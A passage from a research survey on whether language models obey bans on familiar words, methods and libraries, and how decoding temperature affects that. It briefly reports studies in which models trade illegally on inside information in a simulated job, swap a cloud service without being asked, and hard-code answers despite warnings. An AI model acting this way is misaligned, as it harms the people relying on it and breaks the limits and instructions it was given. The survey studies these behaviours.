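Mann and colleagues compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability much later, when the instruction's effect should have faded. This comparison cannot distinguish an instruction that backfires from an ordinary recent mention, because any word is likely to be more probable shortly after it has appeared, whether the sentence recommended it or forbade it. They also defined a comparison with prompts that lack the instruction, but their detailed results for each model use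 the later probability as the baseline. A large ratio can also leave a word very unlikely. A factor of 9,000 would raise a word's probability from one in ten million to about one in a thousand, and greedy decoding would almost certainly still pick another word.

Both studies found that mentioning a forbidden word can raise its probability, but they differ on how common this is and where in the network it happens. Mann and colleagues present it as the general result of a "do not mention" instruction, while Rana, who compared each prompt with and without the instruction, found it in a minority of cases. Mann and colleagues switched off attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and traced most of the increase to 15 to 20 of them. The heads that amplified the forbidden word most were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. In Rana's experiments, the increase came from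 feed-forward networks in the last layers. Both could be right, since attention in the middle layers may pass on information about the forbidden word that later layers turn into a higher score, but neither study tested this.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, had better controls. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", and either asked it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or left bears out altogether. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the model's internal activations. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt never mentioned it. A full white-bear effect would require the concept to be easier to detect when forbidden than when requested, and in general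 it was not.

The model's replies, all from greedy decoding, named the concept 48.3% of the time when the prompt asked for it, 10.0% when the prompt left it out, and 0% when the prompt forbade it. The 0% may partly result from the method, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded replies that named a forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression. Still, the result is plausible for prompts of this kind, because it is much easier to describe the Arctic without mentioning bears than to answer a question about the capital of France without mentioning Paris.

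Naming the forbidden words also helps a great deal in Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word for others to guess without using five related words on a card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play it with 194 Italian cards. Without the list of forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B happened to stay within the rules on 34.0% of the cards. With the list and an instruction to avoid the words, it did so on 91.2%. For gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning switched off, the figures were 24.7% and 72.2%.

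Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the words without naming them, by steering Gemma's internal activations away from the features most associated with them, but compliance reached only 55.7%. Rana recommends wording such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". This might help with prompts where priming occurs, but it would need testing before anyone could assume it is safer in general.

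Model size seems to matter for priming as well. In a side experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues added "not" to their false statements, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". The smaller Pythia-160M preferred the city in the statement 96% of the time without "not" and 97% with it. For Pythia-12B, the figure fell from 51% to 9%.

How a larger model uses "not" is less settled. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces the effect of negation through a model's components. Attention in the middle layers mostly builds a representation of the negated idea, such as "not in Europe", and only weakly suppresses words like "Europe". Feed-forward layers then promote words that fit that representation. If forbidden-word instructions work in a similar way, compliance depends on the model having another word to promote. That would help explain why one-word questions with a single natural answer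 are so hard, although the study examined negated concepts, not bans on particular words.

### When a remembered fact beats one in the prompt

A larger body of research examines when language models produce a fact from training instead of a contradictory one in the prompt. It shows what changes the token scores before temperature is applied, and by how much, but much of it uses greedy decoding and so can't show the effect of temperature.

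In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions at temperature zero. A typical question was who directed a certain film. The study used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. When one false sentence came before the question, most models repeated it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99% of the time.

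The models resisted more when they had answered the question themselves before a "new source" contradicted them. The first two columns below show how often they switched to the false answer, for the least and most viewed thirds of the subjects. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the models were told to answer from their own knowledge and ignore the false sentence.

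| Model | Switched, obscure subjects | Switched, well-known subjects | Followed the false sentence when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

In four of the five models, facts about well-known subjects were clearly harder to dislodge. Across all five, each 2.7-fold increase in page views cut the odds of switching by 31% to 40%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's figure for well-known facts, but its results table shows that this belongs to the obscure ones.)

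However, fame is an imperfect proxy for certainty. When shown no false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so some of the "remembered" facts were wrong guesses. The model's first answer was also already in the conversation when the contradiction appeared. Some of the resistance may come from staying consistent with that earlier text, although that alone would not explain why fame mattered.

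When the same 100 questions came with the opposite instruction, to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time, even for well-known subjects. Under greedy decoding, one clear instruction was enough to override the facts the models had learned in training. This fits the view that the outcome depends on how the instruction changes the scores, and rules out the idea that temperature zero always produces the learned fact.

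Clear instructions are not always enough, though. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used greedy decoding to find questions that a model consistently answered the same way. They then supplied a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it, and varied the task. One of their models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Rana studied. When told to use only the passage, it was 78.8% accurate if the passage agreed with its memory and 47.2% accurate if the passage plausibly contradicted it. When it was told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 48.5%. Conflict with the source it was supposed to ignore therefore lowered accuracy by a similar amount under both instructions.

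GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model, had the same problem. When it was supposed to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it was supposed to rely only on the passage, an implausible contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points. Conflict had little effect when the task was just to copy the sentence that contained the answer.

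That last result may explain why Jeripity Venkata's models did so well with document-only instructions. The document was one short sentence that stated the false answer outright, so following it was close to copying. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and multiple-choice questions, which require more interpretation and give remembered facts more chances to interfere.

Wording the instruction more strongly did not reliably help. Changing it from "based only on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. Sun and colleagues report that the pattern of results stayed the same at every strength of wording. On the passage-only task, though, their table shows that Mistral-7B scored higher with contradictory passages than with agreeing ones, the reverse of their main finding.

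The strength of a remembered fact also varies. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models clearly held on to famous capitals more than obscure ones, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. Those two may have seen so much text that they remember even obscure capitals firmly, or the measure of fame may fit their training data badly. Larger models tended to hold on to remembered facts more, though model families differed widely. A fluent passage supporting the false claim raised the share of answers that followed the prompt in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. The 95-point swing in Qwen3-14B came from a trivial change in wording. The model never gave the remembered capital in the standard question format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

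The same study offers a check on how much greedy decoding itself contributes. Fouilhé and colleagues classified each response twice, once from the model's greedy output and once by comparing the probabilities of the two complete answers without decoding. The shares of remembered answers from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98, so for answers as short as a city name, greedy decoding reflected the model's preference between the two almost exactly. The correlation was lower, at 0.73, for the shares of answers that followed the prompt, mainly because greedy decoding sometimes produced a third answer.

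Some models contain a rough internal counterpart of temperature called *entropy neurons*. These few units in the last layer change how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, but mostly preserve the tokens' ranking. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) disabled 12 of them in Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, by fixing each at its average value. The prompts stated a falsehood and then began to repeat it, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". With the neurons disabled, some greedy answers changed from the remembered "English" to the supplied "Japanese".

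Disabling these neurons left more than 99% of the remembered answers unchanged. Only 0.4% switched to the supplied answer, compared with 0.2% when Tighidet and colleagues disabled random neurons instead. Where the model had originally given neither answer, 2.5% of cases switched to the supplied one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. A greedy answer can change only if a different token ranks first, and temperature doesn't change the ranking, so these neurons must do slightly more than a temperature setting does.

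## The view that low temperature protects constraints

The practical case for low temperature starts with prompts where a compliant token ranks first at every step. On these prompts, greedy decoding never breaks the rule, and random sampling can only add violations.

### How small risks add up

A risk that hardly matters for one word can matter a great deal over a long text. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of sampling a violating token at each of 1,000 steps. The chance that the whole output complies is

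$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If each step is a choice between one compliant token and one violating token, halving the temperature squares the odds. The risk of a violation at each step falls to about one in a million, and 99.9% of outputs comply.

The argument is old. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes it as a criticism based on "snowballing errors" and states it for tasks with a single correct response. Most user constraints are less strict, because many different continuations satisfy them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the same 37% from a 1% risk at each of 100 tokens, then argues that real models don't behave this way.

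The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, which is crude. A ban on a library matters mainly where a program imports or calls something, and most other tokens carry almost no risk. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore separate $k$ key tokens from the rest of an $n$-token output:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the two error rates. With ten key tokens at a 1% risk each and no risk elsewhere, 90% of outputs comply, however long they are. They suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, though they have not fitted the formula to data. That may hold for a banned library, but a rule about how every sentence must start applies more often as the text gets longer.

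Violations can also cluster. In the 1,000-step example, an output contains one violating token on average. If violations came in groups of ten and the average stayed the same, about 90% of outputs would contain none.

Dependence can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which errors stay in the text and raise the risk of error at later steps. If each error added 0.1 percentage points to the risk at every later step, a 0.1% risk would grow to about 0.27% by step 1,000. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. When a single violation is enough to break a rule, only the first violation counts, so this effect matters only if smaller errors make that first violation more likely.

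There is some evidence that temperature affects how errors build up. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a Llama model repeatedly translated 30 news documents between English and French. Near temperature zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at $T = 1$ it kept falling.

### Long outputs at high temperature

Common sampling settings remove much of the risk in the 1,000-step example. Rana's top-p of 0.9, for instance, would nearly always exclude a violating token with a probability of 0.1%. The 37% figure therefore applies to plain sampling from the whole vocabulary.

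High temperatures undo this protection. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens top-p kept at each step in ten open models. The median was 2 at $T = 1$ and about 90,000 at $T = 2$, because higher temperatures flatten the probabilities and top-p then needs more tokens to reach 90%.

The effect was large for coding agents, which issue long series of commands that must be exactly right. At $T = 1$, Qwen3.5-9B fixed between 33 and 37 of 100 real software issues, whichever sampling method it used. At $T = 2$, it fixed none with top-p and 51 with top-nσ, a method that keeps only tokens with scores close to the highest, usually just one. When Roush and colleagues made top-nσ always keep a second token, malformed commands at $T = 2$ rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt. This is good evidence for the protective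 view, because it shows that when the model ranks the one correct token first, allowing even the second-ranked token causes errors.

The same paper contains the best evidence against treating greedy decoding as the safe choice for long outputs. Greedy decoding solved 30.6% of recent competition math problems, compared with about 40% for top-nσ. Across two sets of problems, 50% to 61% of the greedy attempts ended with the model repeating itself in a loop, which can prevent it from giving an answer that meets the user's constraints.

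High temperature also affects some models much more than others. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Between $T = 0.7$ and $T = 1.3$, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six more often ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers. These outputs fail to follow the prompt because the text breaks down, not because the model reverts to a familiar answer. Low temperature can therefore reduce the violation rate without reducing reversion.

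The effect is milder in code. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), when the decoder did not enforce the programming language's rules, programs had more syntax and type errors at higher temperatures, especially with smaller models.

For simple format rules, temperature may hardly matter. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B always replied with only a number, as instructed, at every temperature from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding, Mixtral-8x7B followed the same instruction 58.8% of the time and added unwanted text otherwise. At $T = 1$ it complied 56.7% of the time, so low temperature offered it little protection.

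### A decoder that sets its own temperature

Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) show where in a text low temperature helps. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, they asked Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct to write short stories in which every sentence begins with a word starting with "Ab". They added a small network that reads the model's internal state before each token and chooses a temperature between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stayed fixed, so the network could influence the story only through temperature.

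To train the network, they generated 16 stories for each title, drawing the temperatures at random from the network's current preferences. A reward model, which is a separate model that scores the quality of text, rated the stories. From the four with the highest ratings, they chose the story with the largest share of "Ab" sentences. From the four with the lowest, they took the story with the smallest share as the rejected example. Training then minimised

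$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P(\tau^c) - \beta \log P(\tau^r)\big).$$

Here $\tau^c$ and $\tau^r$ are the series of temperatures that produced the chosen and rejected stories, $P$ is the probability the network gives to each series, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. Minimising this makes the network more likely to choose the temperatures that produced the better story.

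After training, the network used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the others. Dhuliawala and colleagues then compared its stories with stories generated at fixed temperatures. A score of 50% in the table would mean the two did equally well.

| Fixed temperature | Learned decoder's win rate on the "Ab" rule | Learned decoder's win rate on story quality |
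|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.4 | 58.1% | 48.3% |
| 0.6 | 68.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.8 | 77.9% | 36.5% |
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 31.5% |

Greedy decoding followed the rule almost as well as the learned decoder, and high fixed temperatures did much worse. The reward model rated the high-temperature stories higher, but its input didn't include the rule. These results are win rates, so they don't measure the share of sentences that followed the rule under greedy decoding.

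The two average temperatures make sense, because the first word determines whether a sentence complies. After that, almost any word is acceptable, and some randomness can improve the story with little risk of breaking the constraint.

The result cannot settle the wider question, because training rewards low temperature at the start of a sentence only if an "Ab" word usually ranks first there. If "The" had still ranked first, low temperature would have produced more violations, and training would have pushed the network towards higher temperatures. The experiment therefore shows that low temperature preserved compliance that the instruction had already achieved. Compliance was still imperfect, since three of the ten sentences in the paper's sample story begin with "Around", "Amidst" and "And".

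### Molecules at different temperatures

In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA3-8B, also a 2024 model, write molecules as text strings at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They prompted it for molecules that are easy to synthesise. An output succeeded if it described a chemically valid molecule with a synthetic-accessibility score of 4 or less, where lower scores mean easier synthesis.

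The success rate rose slightly as the temperature increased from 0.25 to about 1, then fell at 1.25 and 1.5. The drop above 1 supports the view that low temperature protects constraints, but lowering the temperature below 1 brought no improvement. No run used greedy decoding.

The fall in success may also have little to do with the constraint. In the main results at $T = 1$, 87.2% of the outputs were valid molecules and 84.6% were successes, so about 97% of the valid molecules met the constraint. Most of the failures were strings that described no possible molecule. Validity fell along with success at the two highest temperatures, which suggests that randomness mainly caused errors in the notation.

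### Whether these rules oppose the model's habits

One objection is that neither experiment forbids the answer the model is most likely to give. If a model would mostly satisfy a rule anyway, its success is weak evidence about whether it reverts to learned patterns.

The objection is strong for the molecule results. LLaMA3-8B produced drug-like molecules 48.8% of the time when prompted for them, and 52.2% of the time when prompted only for molecules that are easy to synthesise. Asking for drug-likeness made little difference, so the success rates in this study may mostly reflect the kind of molecule the model generates by default.

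It is weaker for the stories, because the "Ab" rule excludes "The", "She" and nearly every other ordinary way to begin a sentence. But the model doesn't favour any one opening as strongly as it favours "Paris", and each "Ab" sentence adds to a pattern that the model can continue. The model has no such pattern to continue when it must avoid the only natural answer to a question.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer case. Models had to turn arithmetic expressions into word problems without using mathematical notation, the form in which they had just read the expressions. With greedy decoding, Phi-4's outputs passed the notation check 97% of the time, so a model can avoid a familiar form at temperature zero. Accuracy was also highest at temperature zero, but it depended both on following the ban and on whether a second model could reconstruct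 the expression from the word problem. The study didn't measure how often Phi-4 would have used notation without the ban.

Greedy decoding did slightly worse than sampling on Rana's high-pressure prompts, which are a harder test. The protective view does not account well for such prompts, because the model's most likely token often already breaks the constraint.

### When both views are right

Low temperature protects a constraint at steps where a compliant token ranks first and undermines it at steps where a forbidden token ranks first. Both views can therefore be right about different models on the same task.

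*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated job where they could trade illegally on inside information. Each model ran 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6, after which the rate fell. Qwen3 235B broke it in 1.7% of runs at temperature zero and about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 broke it in 59% to 76% of runs at all temperatures, with a slight decline as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to trade illegally at every temperature.

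Low temperature protected the two models that mostly complied under greedy decoding, but was slightly worse for Mistral, which mostly did not comply. The scenario tests whether a model will break the law, so it is only an analogy for a user's ban on a familiar answer.

A single output can contain both kinds of step. Take the earlier example, with its 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, and add one step at which the familiar, forbidden choice has a probability of 60%. If every step is a choice between two tokens, these are the chances that the whole output complies:

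| Temperature | 1,000 low-risk steps | The same steps plus one that favours the forbidden choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

With the extra step, compliance is highest at a moderate temperature, and greedy decoding always fails even though it gets 1,000 of the 1,001 steps right. A long program could easily have this structure if the user has banned a popular library. Low temperature would prevent stray errors in most of the code, but would also make the model import the banned library whenever importing it is the most likely option.

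## How often models return to a method they were told to avoid

When a user clearly bans a single method, models seem to return to it fairly rarely. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) found that models followed 90.5% of the coding rules that went against their usual practice, and that most of the failures came from two rules about web page styling. Compliance falls much further as the number of bans grows, but the tasks also become harder, so fewer of those failures are clearly cases of a model returning to a banned method.

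The experiments that measure how often models return to a method they were told to avoid ran each model at a single temperature or didn't report the temperature. They show how often models revert, but not how much greedy decoding adds to this.

### Denial prompting

In 2024, *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* built a dataset called NeoCoder from 199 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The paper used denial prompting, which bans a technique found in a model's solution and then asks for a new solution. GPT-4 wrote a program for each problem and then, without seeing the earlier conversation, listed the techniques in it. The procedure randomly picked one that wasn't already banned and added the ban to the problem. GPT-4 then tried again with its earlier attempts still in the conversation, and the cycle repeated for up to five bans.

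The researchers then gave each problem and its bans to the models they wanted to test, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 also judged whether the new programs used a banned technique. These are the results for GPT-4 itself, in a version from November 2023, so they are now history:

| Bans | Problems | Passed the tests | Kept every ban | Did both | 70% chance per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 16% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
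| 1 | 199 | 12% | 75% | 8% | 70% |
| 2 | 198 | 7% | 46% | 4% | 49% |
| 3 | 194 | 5% | 33% | 2% | 34% |
| 4 | 176 | 2% | 26% | 0% | 24% |
| 5 | 97 | 2% | 14% | 0% | 17% |

The last column shows how often a model would obey every ban if it had a 70% chance of obeying each one, independently of the others. These figures closely match GPT-4's compliance. Its fall from 75% to 14% is therefore roughly what one would expect from adding more bans, and doesn't show that GPT-4 got worse at obeying each one.

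Most of GPT-4's failures with one ban were not reversion either, since about 67% of its programs avoided the banned technique but failed the tests. Another 21% used the technique and still failed. Only about 3.5% passed by using it, and these are the clearest cases of GPT-4 going back to a familiar method that worked.

GPT-4's pass rate fell with every ban, so it was evidently changing its programs, often for the worse. The tests did not check for banned methods, so repeating its usual programs would have kept its pass rate at about 16%.

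GPT-4 struggled with these problems even without bans. The procedure also doesn't check whether a program is correct before banning one of its techniques, or whether the problem can still be solved afterwards. Many of the bans cover basic tools such as loops and "if" statements, and even an easy problem can become awkward to solve without them.

It can be hard to tell whether a program uses a technique. In a pilot study, GPT-4 found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer had identified. Three people judged a sample of NeoCoder outputs for *CreativityPrism*, and their agreement was 0.471 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *CreativityPrism* also tested 17 later models on NeoCoder at a temperature of 0.75, but the scores it discusses come from the versions without bans, so they don't show how often those models comply with a ban.

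### Reversion or inability

A model may use a banned method because it is following a learned pattern or because it can't solve the problem another way. The violation rate counts both cases. A low rate also doesn't necessarily show that a model follows constraints, since a model that never uses recursion would satisfy a ban on recursion anyway.

Researchers can identify irrelevant bans by giving the model the same task without the ban and recording which method it uses. Rana's semantic pressure is a no-constraint baseline of this kind for single words. Zhu and colleagues had one for coding style. Without guidance, their agents never made the choice that the written rule called for, so their later compliance must have come from the rule.

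A feasibility check shows whether the model had a workable alternative to the banned method. The easier version is to find any program that obeys the ban and passes the tests, which proves that the task is possible. A stricter version is to ask the tested model to use a particular alternative and check that it can.

Suppose a researcher tells a model not to use a certain library in 100 programming tasks. Without the ban, the model uses the library in 60 of them. With the ban, it still uses the library in 12, all from the same 60. The violation rate is 12% across all the tasks, but 20% across those where the model used the library without the ban. The researcher then asks the model to solve those 12 tasks with a specific alternative library, and it succeeds in nine. Those nine violations are reversion in the strict sense, while the other three may have occurred because the model couldn't solve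 the tasks without the banned library.

NeoCoder has a partial baseline for GPT-4, because the first banned method always comes from a program GPT-4 wrote without restrictions. It doesn't check whether the problems can still be solved under the bans, so its later rows are hard to interpret.

### Bans with a known solution

*CreativeBench* adds that check. It starts from difficult Python problems and has one model ban a choice made in the current solution, such as an operator or a type of loop. A second model then revises the solution to satisfy all the bans so far, using feedback from the tests and from a judge that looks for banned choices. If it succeeds within a few attempts, the new version of the problem enters the benchmark and the first model adds another ban; otherwise the process stops. Every version in the benchmark therefore has at least one solution that passed both the tests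 and the judge.

Even so, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved fewer than 60% of these problems in a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 23.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Rana studied, solved 4.1%. The temperature was 0.1, which *CreativeBench* treats as greedy decoding. That is nearly right, because at 0.1 a token with a probability of 60% would be chosen over one with 40% about 98% of the time.

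These scores don't measure how often models violate the bans, because a model can fail by writing a program that obeys them but doesn't work. The benchmark also leaves out problems that GPT-4 solved in all five attempts, which partly explains the low scores. A known solution doesn't prove that the tested model could have found it, because the model that built the benchmark had an existing program to revise and several chances to correct its mistakes.

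In one problem, the program must calculate how many hamburgers a cook can make from the ingredients in stock and a budget for buying more. The usual method is binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers, but the benchmark bans it. A simple alternative is to start at zero and add a very large power of ten as many times as the budget allows, then do the same with each smaller power.

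The compliant program printed in the paper is wrong. Suppose a hamburger needs one piece of bread and one sausage, each costing 1, and the cook has 100 sausages, no bread and a budget of 100. The cook can buy 100 pieces of bread and make 100 hamburgers, but the program returns 50 because it counts the cost of both ingredients for every extra hamburger. A feasibility check based on tests will accept such a program if the tests miss the mistake.

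One task in *CreativeBench* is to print a table that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius without the usual formula, which multiplies by 5/9, or any direct equivalent. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct multiplied by 1/3 + 2/9, which equals 5/9. *CreativeBench* presents this as a creative solution, but a stricter judge could reasonably call it a violation.

### A few stubborn rules

Everyday programming rules are usually less extreme than a ban on loops. Tang tested everyday rules in more than 830 requests to 11 models, sent through a desktop coding assistant made by Tencent, where Tang works. The paper does not report the temperature.

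The main compliance test had 12 tasks, including web pages, servers and Python tools, with six rules each. Two of the six were "counter-intuitive", meaning that Tang expected them to oppose the models' default approach. One required the model to analyse code with text patterns instead of Python's own parser. Tang based these labels on judgement, not on runs without the rules, so the test has no measured baseline.

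Across 247 completed runs, the programs followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones. The gap comes mostly from two rules about CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. One task required CSS Modules, which keep the styling in a separate file, and 17 of 21 programs put it in the page's code instead. Another forbade such "inline" styles, and 19 of 21 programs used them. At most 10 of the 452 checks on the other counter-intuitive rules failed, or about 2%. Tang reports failure rates of 10% to 100% on counter-intuitive rules, but this range leaves out the many rules that no program broke.

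Habit may well have contributed to the two CSS results, but it is probably not the only cause, because both tasks also gave models practical reasons to use inline styles. The first task required the whole answer in a single file, although CSS Modules need a second one. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict and 17 to habit, but that would make 22 failures in 21 runs, and every run had the same conflicting rules. The other task seems to be a long scrolling list that displays only the visible rows. Such a program calculates each row's position as the user scrolls, and usually sets that position with inline styles.

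In a follow-up with Claude Opus, Tang tried eight bans unrelated to CSS, with nine runs each. The model followed seven of them in all 63 runs, including bans on Python's logging module and on its most common way of formatting text. All nine programs broke the eighth ban, which was on urllib, a standard Python library for handling web addresses and requests. They sent their requests by another method, as the task required, but used part of urllib to split the web address into its components.

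A few lines of ordinary text handling would have done the same job, so the model had a workable alternative. It had also changed the main part of the program to comply, and reverted only in a small supporting step. (Another possibility is that it took the ban to cover only urllib's functions for sending requests.)

The missing temperature affects how to interpret this result. If the model assigned urllib a 60% probability in each run, sampling at $T = 1$ would produce nine violations in nine runs only 1% of the time, but greedy decoding would produce them every time. So either the model strongly preferred urllib despite the ban, or the assistant used a low temperature and the preference may have been slight.

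Rewording the rules made no detectable difference. Average compliance was 97.2% when Tang wrote them as terse tags, 96.3% as short phrases and 97.0% as full sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between tags and full sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points. Tang varied only the wording, though, and did not test whether step-by-step guidance on the alternative would help.

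Tang's scoring program first counted 73 violations in the main test, but corrections reduced this to 47. More than a third of the apparent violations were therefore scoring errors, some of them caused by banned names that appeared only in comments. This is a good reason to be cautious about automatically measured violation rates.

### Favourite libraries and outdated interfaces

Models have strong preferences among libraries when the user expresses none. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) examined eight models and found that their use of NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, differed from the reference solutions in up to 45% of tasks. The models also strongly favoured Python. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models replaced a cloud service in existing code without being asked. Nobody in these cases had forbidden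 the model's choice, so the findings are baselines that show which habits a ban would have to overcome.

Outdated interfaces provide a more direct test. A library's interface, meaning the functions it offers and how a program must call them, changes between versions. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes from Python libraries. Of these, 128 modified an existing function, 97 added a new one, and 45 removed or phased out a function that had a recommended replacement. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before December 2023, so the models could not have learned the changes in training. Each prompt contained a short notice describing one change. The paper's description of the set-up gives no temperature.

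With only this short notice, 25.4% of the programs did not reflect the change. CodeLlama-13B had the worst result, using the recommended replacement for a removed function in only 16% of cases. When the prompt also included documentation for the new interface, CodeLlama-13B used the replacement in 89% of cases, and the share of all programs that did not reflect the change fell to 7.1%.

Much of the original failure was therefore probably due to missing information about how the new functions worked, which the documentation supplied. But even with the documentation, only 66% of the programs that at least partly adopted the change ran successfully.

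Ashik and colleagues then looked at the failures that remained under their most helpful prompt, which included the documentation, asked the model to reason first, and told it to check its program before answering. For removed functions, the model was told to check, among other things, that the old function did not appear. Of 2,970 programs, 195 still ignored the change, and 16.4% of those 195 (about 32 programs, or 1% of the total) used only the old interface.

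The true rate of reversion may be higher, because another 42.1% of the 195 left out the required change and some of these may have called a modified function in the old way. Counting all of them would raise the rate to about 4%. Another language model made the classifications, and it agreed with human labels about nine times in ten, which is too rough to measure such small rates precisely. Still, these older models seldom reverted outright to the old interface when given an explicit notice and adequate documentation.

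### Solving a problem instead of translating it

Some habits concern how a model works rather than what its answer contains. For example, a language model can translate a scheduling problem into a formal program and leave the rest to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy the problem's conditions. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, checked whether three reasoning models (which write out long workings before they answer) left the search to the solver.

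In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model tried out values for the solution in its working, often until it had the complete answer. Most of the prompts told the model to let the program solve the problem, and for those prompts the figure was 91%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B ran at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The paper gives no temperature for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The researchers then added one of two explicit warnings. The first warned against working out the answer in advance and writing it into the program, and the second against calculating with the problem's values at all. Each included an example of acceptable and unacceptable working. Without a warning, solving took up an average of 20% of the models' working. The warnings lowered this by 5.3 and 5.8 percentage points, or about a quarter, and left accuracy unchanged.

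The warnings had a much larger effect on the worst programs. On one set of meeting-planning problems, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 programs without the warnings that only printed an answer from its own working. With the warnings, the counts were zero and one. Some of the remaining programs still relied on choices the model had made in its working, such as the order in which to meet people. A user who checked the programs only for copied answers would therefore see far more compliance than one who also read the working.

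Amonkar and colleagues tested whether the models needed to solve the problems in order to write good programs. In two of the four problem sets, they replaced the names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The two models tested this way wrote 97% less of the unwanted working, and their accuracy did not fall. These models could evidently write the programs without solving the problems first, so inability doesn't explain why they had kept solving them despite the warnings.

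## Whether step-by-step reasoning weakens the pull of a familiar solution

The reasoning models that Amonkar and colleagues tested kept solving problems in their written reasoning even when the prompt warned them against it. In principle, written reasoning could make a model more or less likely to revert to a familiar solution. A model that restates the user's condition and checks its answer against it has more chances to comply, and reasoning does help when earlier turns of a conversation contradict an instruction. But long reasoning also gives a model more chances to revert to a familiar solution, which later tokens then build on.

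### Infertile rabbits

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* with ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 familiar problems, each with one condition changed so that the answer is different. Thirty-four come from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 50 come from the hardest level of MATH500, another set of competition problems. The other 80 are variations on ten well-known puzzles.

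One puzzle starts from Fibonacci's rabbits. In the original, a newborn pair produces another pair every month once it is two months old, and so does each of its descendants. The number of pairs in month $n$ is last month's number plus the births, and there is one birth for every pair that was alive two months ago:

$$F_n = F_{n-1} + F_{n-2}.$$

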